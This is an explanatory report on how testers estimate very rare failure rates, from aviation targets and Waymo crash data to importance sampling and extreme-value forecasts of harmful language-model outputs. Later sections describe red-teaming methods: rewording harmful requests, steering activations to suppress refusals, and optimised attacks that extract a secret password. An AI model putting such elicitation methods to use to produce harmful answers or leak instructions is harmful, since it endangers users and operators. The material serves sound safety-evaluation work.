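According to the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a guide for manufacturers of large aircraft, the rule covers a stall warning system, for example, but not the aircraft's inherent tendency to stall. Separate rules cover most of the structure and certain engine failures. The target therefore does not limit the total risk of a flight, which also includes pilot error and bad weather.

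One catastrophe in 1,000 years is about one in 8.8 million hours, close to the aviation objective for all systems combined. Airlines have shown that a very complex technology can reach a low overall risk. According to the National Academies, the fatality risk on commercial jets in 2022 was 0.11 per million flights. At that rate, someone who took one flight a day would on average fly for about 25,000 years before a fatal accident.

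### Comparison with what the model would replace

A fixed target can exclude a model that would prevent harm. Suppose the people who now do the screening miss 30 of the 100 hazards a year, the same share of inserted cancers that radiologists missed in the hospital study by Evans and colleagues. The operator should then expect 3 catastrophes a year. Replacing these people with the 90 percent model would reduce that to 1 and save $200 million a year, while the model's false alarms would cost about $10 million. The model would do this even though it is 1,000 times worse than the target.

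Self-driving cars provide the best real data for such a comparison. Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It compares its crashes with the number that average human drivers would have over the same distance in the same areas:

| Crash outcome | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
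|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

The crash counts follow from the reductions that Waymo publishes. The intervals come from a Poisson calculation, a standard method for counts of independent events, with the human rate taken as exact. They account only for chance.

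The largest reduction is based on three crashes. Waymo classifies a crash as serious from the police report, and records the severity as unknown if it cannot get the report in time. If three more crashes turned out to be serious, the reduction would fall from 95 to 90 percent. The human rates are uncertain too. Waymo adjusts them for where its cars drive, and raises the human rate for crashes with any injury because people do not report about a third of injury crashes to the police. It does not adjust the serious-injury rate for underreporting, which probably makes its cars look slightly worse in that comparison.

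*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an independent study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, reached a similar conclusion from fewer miles, about 50 million driverless Waymo miles up to the end of 2024. Companies had to report even trivial contacts until June 2025, so the researchers read each incident description and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. Waymo's rate of such crashes was 0.32 times the human rate (95 percent confidence interval 0.25 to 0.40). For crashes with nonfatal injuries, the ratio was 0.19 (0.11 to 0.32).

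About half of the Waymo cars in these crashes were empty, so part of the difference in injuries comes from having fewer people to hurt, not from driving skill. Teoh and colleagues regard this as a statistical bias, although it could also be a real benefit to the public. Robotaxis might also add traffic, but if they have 82 percent fewer injury crashes per mile, they would have to drive more than 5 miles for every human-driven mile they replaced before total injury crashes rose.

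Results for particular kinds of crash need more data. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, found 96 percent fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections over 56.7 million miles, with an interval from 87 to 99 percent. Crashes with cyclists are rarer. Teoh and colleagues found only three, which gave a ratio of 1.19 with an interval from 0.38 to 3.69, consistent with Waymo being either much safer around cyclists than human drivers or much more dangerous. Waymo's larger data set now has 9 injury crashes with cyclists, against 65 expected for human drivers.

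### What the comparison leaves open

Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths because it has not driven far enough to detect a difference. In the study by Teoh and colleagues, human drivers were involved in about 0.022 fatal crashes per million miles, or about 1.1 per 50 million miles. Waymo had none, but a driver with the average human rate would have a 33 percent chance of also having none over 50 million miles.

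In 271.3 million miles, the human rate would produce about 6 fatal crashes. Waymo would need at most 1 to be statistically significantly better by the usual standard. If its true rate were half the human rate, it would have a 20 percent chance of a count that low.

A low death rate would not show how likely a fleet-wide disaster is. Human drivers mostly make their mistakes separately, but a faulty update could reach thousands of cars at once. Suppose every 271 million miles carried a 10 percent chance of an update that caused 600 serious crashes. The expected number of serious crashes from such updates would be 60, which is more than human drivers would have in total over that distance. There would still be a 90 percent chance of seeing no such update, so a record as good as Waymo's would be unsurprising. These figures are invented, but a good average record would not rule them out.

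The acceptable failure rate also depends on which drivers the car is compared with. Teoh and colleagues point out that having fewer crashes than people does not make a car "safe", because the human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Such a car could still be more dangerous than a sober, attentive driver. The average is the right comparison for estimating the effect of replacing a typical mix of drivers with robotaxis, but a family with a careful driver may want to know how the car compares with that person.

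A fallible model is therefore the safer choice if it causes less expected harm than the present arrangement on the same cases, counting any new kinds of failure it introduces, and if its worst failures are no larger or can be contained. Waiting for a better model also prolongs the harm done by the present arrangement. Waymo cites a study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which found that introducing cars only slightly safer than human drivers would prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. Waymo has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the reasoning holds if the early cars really are safer and their use does not delay the better ones.

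### What 90 right answers out of 100 can show

If a model gets 90 of 100 test cases right, the 95 percent confidence interval for its true accuracy runs from about 83 to 94 percent. If the test were repeated many times, about 95 percent of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true accuracy. Over 10,000 similar tasks, the user could expect from about 600 to 1,700 errors.

More tests narrow the confidence interval slowly, because its width is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of cases. With 900 right out of 1,000, the interval runs from 88 to 92 percent.

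How precisely testers can estimate the screening model's miss rate depends on the number of hazardous test cases. If they found 10 misses among 100 hazards, the interval for the miss rate would run from about 5.5 to 17.4 percent. The expected number of catastrophes could then be from 0.6 to 1.7 a year, even if every other number in the calculation were exact.

### The rule of three

Testers who find no failures at all still cannot conclude that the failure rate is zero. As before, the chance of no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)^n, where p is the failure rate. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance is just 5 percent:

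(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

If a system passes every test, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 3 divided by the number of tests, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 1,000 tests without a failure, the bound is 3 in 1,000. If the true rate were higher, the chance of seeing no failures would be less than 5 percent. A million uses could therefore still bring 3,000 failures, though this is an upper bound rather than the expected number.

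Here is what different numbers of clean tests would show about the screening model:

| Hazardous cases tested without a miss | Upper bound on the miss rate | Catastrophes a year at that bound |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 0.95 |
| 300 | 1% | 0.1 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.01 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.001 |

Thirty hazardous cases without a miss are enough to show that the model is probably better than the 90 percent one. Showing that it probably meets the target of one catastrophe in 1,000 years takes 30,000 hazardous cases without a miss. Only 1 ordinary case in 1,000 is hazardous, so testers who took cases as they came would need 30 million, which is 300 years of the operator's work. Testers who counted only the misses that caused catastrophes would need ten times as long. Collecting hazardous cases deliberately would be far quicker than taking cases as they came.

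A good model can easily fail this test. A model with a true miss rate of 1 in 10,000 has only a 5 percent chance of getting through 30,000 hazardous cases without a miss, and one with a tenth of that miss rate has a 74 percent chance. If the model misses one case, testers need about 47,000 cases in total to support the same claim, and about 63,000 if it misses two.

The rule also assumes that the test cases are independent, correctly labelled and typical of real use. If the 30,000 cases were 3,000 sets of ten near-copies, and the model always gave the same answer within a set, they would count as only 3,000 independent tests. If 1 in 1,000 of the 30,000 cases were wrongly labelled as hazardous, a perfect model could appear to miss about 30.

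### Why testing alone cannot show extremely low rates

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Road accidents in the United States were killing 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95 percent confidence that their death rate was no higher, self-driving cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death, which is 3 divided by the existing rate. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the cars' death rate to within 20 percent would take about 8.8 billion miles.

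Waymo has driven almost 275 million miles. That distance would meet Kalra and Paddock's condition only if no one had died in a crash involving its cars, but Waymo reports deaths and serious injuries together. This mileage shows that a test can become feasible once a company has a large fleet on the road, although the public then takes part in it.

The aviation target of one failure per billion hours would take much more testing to show. By the rule of three, it requires 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. A thousand copies running at once would still need 340 years.

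Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that no statistical method avoids this problem. They considered two shortcuts. The first is to track how the failure rate falls as developers fix faults and extrapolate the trend, but supporting such low rates this way also takes too much testing. The second is to combine several separately written versions of a program and multiply their failure rates. This assumes that the versions fail independently, but experiments had found that such versions often fail on the same inputs, and confirming independence at such low rates would itself take an impractical amount of testing.

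The screening model illustrates this last difficulty. If the operator adds a backup that fails on only 1 in 1,000 of the hazards the model misses, the pair meets the target of 1 in 10,000. By the rule of three, testers could confirm the backup's rate with 3,000 tests without a failure, but each test has to use a hazard that the model missed. Since the model misses 1 in 10, testers would need about 30,000 hazards to find enough. Testing the pair together would take about the same number, so testing the two parts separately would save no hazardous cases.

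Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). Suppose someone begins with no idea of a system's failure rate and treats every rate as equally plausible. After the system has run for a time T without failing, the chance that it will run for a further time t without failing is

T ÷ (T + t)

A system that has run for one year without failing therefore has only a 50 percent chance of getting through the next. After ten clean years, the chance of another clean year is 91 percent. A clean record supports predictions over periods much shorter than the record, so a few years of testing can't show that a system will operate safely for thousands of years.

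### Prior evidence

One reply is that testers usually have some idea of the failure rate before they begin. They may know how earlier versions performed, or have results from simulations. Waymo, for example, reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its own system driving in them. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging for the kinds of crash that people have, but they don't cover crashes that only a self-driving car would cause.

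Prior evidence can greatly reduce the amount of testing needed, but the result then depends heavily on what testers believed beforehand. Suppose an expert is 90 percent sure that the screening model misses only 1 hazard in 10,000, and thinks that otherwise it misses 1 in 100. After 500 hazardous cases without a miss, the expert should be 99.9 percent sure of the lower rate. The rule of three would require 60 times as many cases.

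If the expert thought the alternative was a miss rate of 1 in 1,000, the same 500 tests would raise confidence only from 90 to 93 percent. A model with that miss rate would pass all 500 tests about 61 percent of the time, so a clean result is weak evidence against that rate. Most of the final confidence comes from the expert's initial opinion. Littlewood and Strigini objected to claims of extremely low failure rates on the same grounds, arguing that anyone who is confident after a feasible amount of testing must have been nearly as confident before it.

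Evidence from an earlier version applies to a new one only if the two are similar in the ways that affect the failure rate. Waymo pools its miles across software releases because dividing them would leave too few for each release. Pooling is reasonable for measuring the service's overall effect, but it doesn't show that the latest release is as safe as the average.

### Design arguments

Aviation engineers rely on the design as well as on tests, so they do not need 340,000 years of testing. FAA rules prohibit a design in which any single failure would be catastrophic, however unlikely. Engineers calculate the chance of combined failures from the parts' known failure rates, and look for common causes that could disable several parts together. For software, they rely on a strict development process instead of a measured failure rate.

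Much of this is hard to apply to a machine-learned model. The National Academies observe that engineers cannot easily specify what such a model should do. Mathematical proofs of its behaviour cover only narrow properties and do not scale to large neural networks, so engineers have to rely on testing to verify it. They can restrict the system to the conditions it was tested in, but if another learned model decides whether those conditions hold, that model will also make mistakes.

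The design argument is stronger when it concerns the equipment around the model. A mechanical stop that physically prevents a machine from reaching a person works whatever the model outputs, and engineers can analyse it with traditional methods. If such a device fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands, and nothing that makes the model miss a hazard can also disable the device, a model that misses 1 hazard in 10 could meet the running example's target. The argument depends mostly on the second condition, which engineers have to support by examining what the model and the device have in common.

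Developers can set out such reasoning in a safety case, a structured argument that links each safety claim to its evidence. The National Academies give the example of UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products. Waymo says it uses a safety case to decide whether a system is ready for release and later checks that decision against crash data. A safety case can still be wrong, for example if its writers overlooked a hazard, but it gives reviewers specific assumptions to challenge.

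### Staged release

The operator can also start with a small number of uses and expand only while the results remain good. Teoh and colleagues, citing company figures, report that Waymo drove 74,000 miles without a human driver in Phoenix in 2020 and 20.9 million there in 2024. Cruise, a competitor, ended its driverless operations in October 2023, the same month one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Cruise was still operating on a limited scale, so the fault exposed fewer people to danger than it would have if the cars had been released nationwide.

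A small release limits the harm but provides little evidence about rare failures. A pilot of 1,000 cases includes only one hazard on average. Even if the model caught all 100 hazards in a year, the upper bound on its miss rate would still be about 3 percent, or 300 times the target. The operator would also have to follow up the cases the model cleared, because most misses would otherwise go unnoticed.

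Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a cautious rule for how fast to expand. With no other evidence, an operator who wants a 90 percent chance of completing the next stage without a failure should limit that stage to one-ninth of the failure-free cases so far. After 90,000 clean cases, that would be 10,000 more. An operator who moves from a clean pilot of 1,000 cases straight to 100,000 a year is relying almost entirely on prior evidence and the design.

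## How can failures too rare to appear in testing be estimated?

Testers can estimate how often very rare failures occur in two main ways. They can test more of the inputs likely to cause failures and then correct for the oversampling, or they can measure how close ordinary inputs come to causing failures and extend the trend. In studies where the estimates could be checked, they were often within about a factor of ten of the actual rate. Both methods usually give estimates that are too low if the tests lack a rare kind of input that causes failures in use.

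### Why ordinary tests find nothing

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives an example in which one prompt in 100 million makes a chat model likely to comply with a request it should refuse. A test of a million prompts has a 99 percent chance of containing no such prompt, while ten billion uses would include about 100. By the rule of three, a test with no failures would still be compatible with up to about 30,000 failures in those ten billion uses.

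Running more tests of the same kind soon becomes impractical. To estimate a failure rate with a standard error of 10 percent of its value, testers need to see about 100 failures. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that this takes 10 million tests when the failure rate is 1 in 100,000. At 1 in 100 million, it would take 10 billion tests, as many as the uses in which the test is supposed to predict failures.

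A failure can be rare because few inputs cause it, or because an input causes it only occasionally. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal 9,999 times and a harmful answer once. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to several models. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of them with randomness switched off. When it answered each request 10,000 times with randomness on, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 percent.

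### Importance sampling

Importance sampling is the standard way to estimate a rare failure by testing more of the inputs likely to cause it. Testers choose inputs from a test distribution in which likely failures are more common than in use, run the model and record which inputs fail. They then give each failure a weight, which is the input's probability in use, p(x), divided by its probability in the test, q(x). For N tests,

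failure rate ≈ (sum of p(x) ÷ q(x) over the failed tests) ÷ N

For example, suppose an improved screening model misses 1 hazard in 10,000, the rate that would limit catastrophes to one in 1,000 years. One percent of hazards are of a difficult kind, and the model misses 1 in 100 of these and none of the others. Testers who took 3,000 hazards as they came would expect 0.3 misses and have a 74 percent chance of seeing none. Instead, they make half of the test difficult:

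| | Difficult hazards | Other hazards |
|---|---|---|
| Share in use | 1% | 99% |
| Share in the test | 50% | 50% |
| Weight of each miss | 0.02 | 1.98 |
| Number tested | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Expected misses | 15 | 0 |
| Expected misses × weight | 0.3 | 0 |

The weighted misses total 0.3, so the estimated miss rate is 0.3 ÷ 3,000, or 1 in 10,000, which matches the true rate. Without the weights, the testers would have reported 15 misses in 3,000, a rate 50 times too high. They would have needed 150,000 hazards sampled at their natural frequency to expect 15 misses.

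The method is much less reliable if the testers are wrong about where the failures are. Suppose the model also misses 1 in 10,000 of the other hazards, so that the true miss rate is about 2 in 10,000. The test would have an 86 percent chance of finding no misses among its 1,500 other hazards, and the estimate would then typically be half the true rate. One miss among them would count as much as 99 misses on difficult hazards and raise the estimate to nearly four times the true rate. The estimates would average out to the true rate over many repetitions, but the testers run the test only once.

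The ideal test distribution would contain only failures, in proportion to how often each occurs in use. Constructing it would require already knowing the failure rate being estimated, so the methods differ mainly in how they approximate the ideal distribution.

### Finding the inputs that fail

Kim and colleagues looked for rare failures by trial and error, changing the names and numbers in simple arithmetic problems to make about 100,000 versions of each. The failures were heavily clustered. On one problem, 82 percent of the errors made by the model gpt-oss-20b came from versions in which two-sevenths of the golf balls were blue. For each of two other models, a similar weak point accounted for more than 80 percent of the errors on one problem.

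The researchers began by testing all versions equally often, then gave more of the tests to names and numbers that had appeared in failures, and repeated this adjustment several times. In the best case, ordinary testing would have needed 156 times as many runs for the same precision. The researchers could also distinguish models that were all more than 99.9 percent accurate. On one problem, gpt-oss-20b failed 0.025 percent of the time, while Qwen2.5-Math-7B failed 2.4 times as often, at 0.061 percent.

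The search adjusts its test distribution using only the failures it has already found, so if the early rounds contain none, the distribution does not change. Kim and colleagues left out combinations of model and problem that produced too few failures to measure. Their method therefore suits failure rates of around 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 better than rates of 1 in 100 million.

Engineers can use a simpler model of the system to guide testing. DNV, a company that certifies ships and industrial systems, describes this approach for autonomous ships, drones and robots in *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*. Testers first train a statistical model to predict the boundary between safe and unsafe conditions, and choose new tests near it. They then concentrate testing where failures seem likely, and use the weighted results to calculate an upper bound on the failure rate.

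Testers draw only a share α of the tests from the region where they suspect failures, and the rest from ordinary operating conditions, in case their guide to that region is poor. No test's weight can then exceed 1 ÷ (1 − α). If half of the tests are targeted, for example, the largest possible weight is 2, which limits how far one unexpected failure can move the estimate.

The experiments behind DNV's account involved a simulated car and drone. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, began with combinations of speed and distance from which a car could always brake in time, according to a simplified calculation. The calculation assumed harder braking than the simulation used. Collisions occurred in about 0.85 percent of cases, nearly all in a small region at the edge of the supposedly safe set. With importance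 sampling, the error of the upper bound fell almost in inverse proportion to the number of tests, whereas in ordinary testing it fell only in inverse proportion to the square root of that number.

The drone had to stay within a range of heights, and its true failure rate was about 1.37 percent. After a million simulated flights, importance sampling gave an upper bound of 1.38 percent, and ordinary testing gave one of 1.43 percent. The guide missed some failures, which reduced the benefit. Because the failure rate was near 1 in 100, the result also doesn't show that the approach works when the rate is 1 in a million. DNV adds that any such bound depends on how well the simulator matches the real system and whether the assumed operating conditions are right.

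### Rare outputs of language models

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested importance sampling on much rarer events. They used three small language models and eight kinds of random text, such as strings of Spanish words or fragments of computer code. The event in each test was the model choosing a particular next token (a word or part of a word). They selected tokens with probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000, which they had measured by running each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs. They then allowed each estimation method only about 65,000 runs.

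The importance sampling methods changed the input text to make the target token more likely, then reweighted the results. Another method used ordinary inputs, without searching for a failure. It recorded the model's internal activations on each input, split each record into two parts, and recombined parts from different inputs as if they were independent. About 65,000 records can produce 4 billion combinations, some of which lead to the target token. Both approaches did better than ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did best.

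Searching for failures can be hopeless even when their probability is easy to calculate. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code calculated from its input. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a particular code, but the codes behave like random numbers, so the probability of each one is easy to calculate.

Importance sampling did less well in a later test on the same data. Wu and Hilton had adjusted each method's estimates using the known probabilities, which testers would not have in practice. Parulekar and Liu (2026) left out that adjustment in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. They found that importance sampling often estimated zero probability for the rarest tokens because it found no input that produced them, while the recombination method usually overestimated the probabilities. Parulekar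 and Liu's new method was closer to the truth on average, but the recombination method scored better when they penalised underestimates heavily. If missing a failure would be far worse than taking an unnecessary precaution, an operator may reasonably prefer a method that tends to overestimate.

The events in these experiments were single tokens, which matter little for safety. Angell and colleagues estimated how often a model gives a harmful answer to a particular request. They altered the model's internal activations so that it was less likely to refuse and gave more harmful answers, then weighted each answer by how likely the original model was to produce it. They needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples to match the estimates from 10,000 ordinary samples, and 500 were enough to estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000.

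Small changes in wording had a huge effect on these probabilities. For one hateful request to the model Phi-4, the estimated chance of a harmful answer was about 1 in a million, but 19 percent for one of 25 rewordings. An accurate estimate for one prompt is therefore a poor guide to what will happen when thousands of people ask for the same thing in their own words. The method also needs access to the model's internals, and it relies on another AI model to judge which answers are harmful, so that model's mistakes affect the estimate.

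Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, retrained a copy of the model to produce the rare event more often. For events with probabilities between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion, this method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even with the retraining counted. With 128 samples per estimate from a small model, 95 percent of the estimates were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. The main difficulty was that retraining could make the copy favour a few easily found routes to the event over the others, as in the example of the other hazards.

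Two other methods don't require such a copy. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, use only the original model and pause it at intervals while it writes. At each pause, they duplicate the partial answers that seem to be heading towards the rare event, split each one's weight among its duplicates, and drop some of the other answers. They prove that the estimate is right on average however badly the promising answers are chosen, although poor choices make it less precise.

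*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that uses only a model's prompts and responses, so outsiders can apply it to commercial models. Eshra and colleagues tested 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, for wasteful behaviour such as extremely long answers. The method reaches the rare event in stages. If one prompt in ten produces a long answer, one in ten of those produces a much longer one, and so on, the event at the sixth stage has a probability of 1 in a million. The prompts come from an artificial distribution, however, and Eshra and colleagues caution that their probabilities are meant for comparing models under controlled conditions, not for estimating how often the behaviour happens in real use.

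### Extrapolating from near-failures

Importance sampling works by causing failures, and Schwarzer and Niekum point out that this may be dangerous if the failures are severe. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, instead forecast the worst cases from tests that may have produced no failures.

They begin by measuring each test query's elicitation probability, p, the chance that the model's response to it shows the bad behaviour. A query can have a p of 1 in 10,000 without ever having produced a bad response. They turn each probability into a score:

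score = −ln(−ln p)

The score rises with p and spreads out very small probabilities. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest of many random values, suggests that for many distributions the highest scores follow a simple pattern. If S is the share of queries with a higher score, then

ln S = a × score + b

Jones and colleagues fit this straight line to the ten highest scores in the test. Among n queries, the highest score should be near the level that only 1 in n exceeds. Setting S to 1 ÷ n gives

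highest score among n queries ≈ −(ln n + b) ÷ a

The slope a is negative, so the highest score rises with n. Reversing the first formula turns the score back into a probability, p = e^(−e^(−score)).

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, 1 in 100 has an elicitation probability above 1 in a million, and 1 in 1,000 has one above 1 in 10,000. A line through these two points gives:

| Number of queries | Highest elicitation probability | |
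|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 | forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 | forecast |

Jones and colleagues use the line to forecast three risks:

- Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among all the queries in use, or 1 in 15 for a million queries in the example.
- Behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen level. In the example, 1 query in 100,000 has a probability above 1 in 60.
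- Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one bad response when the model answers each query once, which is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

For a million queries in the example, the aggregate risk (the chance of at least one bad response) is about 74 percent, although even the worst query has only a 1 in 15 chance of producing one. The expected number of bad responses is about 1.3, and most of that total comes from the hundreds of queries just below the very worst.

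### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues mainly tested the method on queries that asked Claude models for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest risk from any single query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72 percent of the time, and too low 34 percent of the time. For comparison, they fitted a log-normal distribution, a common choice for quantities that span many orders of magnitude, to all the test queries. This method's forecasts were too low 72 percent of the time, because a curve fitted to all the queries depends mostly on ordinary ones.

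The average errors, in powers of ten, were:

| Risk | Line through the ten highest | Log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Worst query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Frequency | 0.8 | 3.3 to 4.0 |
| Aggregate, from 1,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50. Since most worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten, some of the others must have been wrong by a very large factor. A developer would need a wide safety margin that still would not cover every case.

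Most of these tests used the probability of one specific sentence, which takes little compute to calculate but leaves out every other way of giving the same instructions. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled complete responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those containing a key term. Their forecasts of whether any query would have an elicitation probability above 50 percent were correct in 75 percent of cases.

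Angell and colleagues combined the two approaches, using importance sampling to measure elicitation probabilities and extreme value theory to extrapolate from them. They used 30 percent of a set of 7,725 reworded requests to predict accurately how bad the worst of the remaining 70 percent would be. The result is encouraging, but the test was mild because the predicted group was only 2.3 times as large as the sample and contained rewordings of the same 309 requests.

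### When the test lacks a rare kind of input

Schwarzer and Niekum tested the forecast on real user prompts labelled toxic. They defined risk as the probability that the response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven language models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. For one set of prompts, chosen to illustrate a large error, it was about 60 times too low.

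They show mathematically that the error in the highest score has three main parts:

forecast − actual = noise + curvature − missing kinds

Noise comes from chance in which inputs appear in the test and in use. Its distribution differs between models only in scale, and it tends to make the forecast too high when the line is fitted to ten scores in the usual way. Curvature arises when the highest scores do not follow a straight line, and it can make the forecast too high or too low. The last part of the error arises when a dangerous kind of input is common enough to occur in use but too rare to be in the test. It always makes the forecast too low, because the line describes only the other kinds.

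A small test can easily miss the rare prompts that cause failures. In one experiment, a model had a secret password in its instructions and had to keep it from users who tried to extract it. In one version, 0.32 percent of the prompts were attacks carefully optimised against the model. A test of 44 prompts had about an 87 percent chance of including none of these attacks, while the 891 prompts that represented real use nearly always included at least one. When the test included none, no line fitted to its 44 scores could have revealed how the model would respond to the attacks.

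Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model so that its worst failures are easier to forecast. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small test group and a large group that represents real-world use. They use the small group to forecast the highest scores in the large group, then adjust the model to reduce the forecast's error. Each input's score can influence the adjustment only in the direction that lowers that input's risk. Without this safeguard, the forecast became more accurate, but the highest chance of leaking the password rose from about 11 percent to more than 50 percent.

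On new passwords, the training reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60, which makes the error about 8 times smaller. In a second experiment, where a simulated agent had to cross a grid without stepping on traps, the training reduced the squared error by a factor of 14. Ordinary training to avoid the traps did about as well, with a factor of 15, so the special training had a clear advantage only in the password game. When the researchers also corrected each forecast for its typical error, the factors in the grid experiment rose to 52 with the special training and 26 with ordinary training.

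A version designed to change the model as little as possible reduced the squared error on the toxic prompts by a factor of 3.2 and improved the forecast for 33 of 40 new sets of prompts. The trained models had at most 8 billion parameters, and most of the tasks were artificial.

Training against a risk score can also make the score less meaningful. The password score covered only the first token of a response, so the model could have learned to leak the password later instead. Schwarzer and Niekum checked 8,064 longer responses from one model. The model leaked the password in 388 of them before training and in none afterwards.

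### What an estimate is worth when an assumption fails

Extrapolation needs a risk score that rises before a failure happens, such as the probability of an offensive first word. A record of whether an AI agent deleted a customer's data doesn't work, because it is the same for every safe run, however close the agent came to deleting the data. Yang and colleagues point out that the ideal score would be the chance that a partly finished run will end in failure, but calculating that chance requires solving the original problem. If the score measures the wrong thing, the forecast may predict the score accurately but be useless for estimating the harm.

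Both methods also require testers to know what inputs the model will receive in use. If the mix of inputs changes, testers can sometimes correct the estimate by recalculating the weights, but they cannot correct for a kind of input they never considered. An importance sampling estimate then covers only the failures that the tests reached, and the true rate is probably higher. Forecasts can be too low for the same reason, so a high forecast is a good reason to delay a release, but a low one is much weaker evidence that the release is safe.

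An estimate that is correct for ordinary use can be far too low once an adversary adapts. Suppose one prompt in 100 million causes a failure, and the developer correctly expects 100 failures in ten billion uses. If someone finds such a prompt and shares it with 1,000 people who each use it ten times, that could cause 10,000 more failures. Jones and colleagues studied only attackers who do not change their approach in response to the model, so their forecasts assume a fixed mix of attempts and don't account for a determined search.

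How far a forecast extrapolates also matters. Jones and colleagues tested forecasts for deployments up to about 1,000 times as large as the test. According to figures cited by Liu and colleagues, ChatGPT receives more than 2.5 billion messages a day, over two million times as many as a test of 1,000 queries. At that volume, a behaviour with a probability of 1 in a million would appear about 2,500 times a day. Jones and colleagues expect the straight line to continue that far, but they had no way to check.

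Before relying on a forecast, an operator who has scored 100,000 inputs can partly check the method by fitting the line to a random 1,000 of them and seeing how well it predicts the highest scores among the rest. If the forecasts are typically ten times too low, the operator should treat a forecast of one catastrophe in 1,000 years as one in 100 years. This check would reveal a trend that curves away from the line, or a kind of input that is rare among the 100,000, but not a kind that is absent from them.
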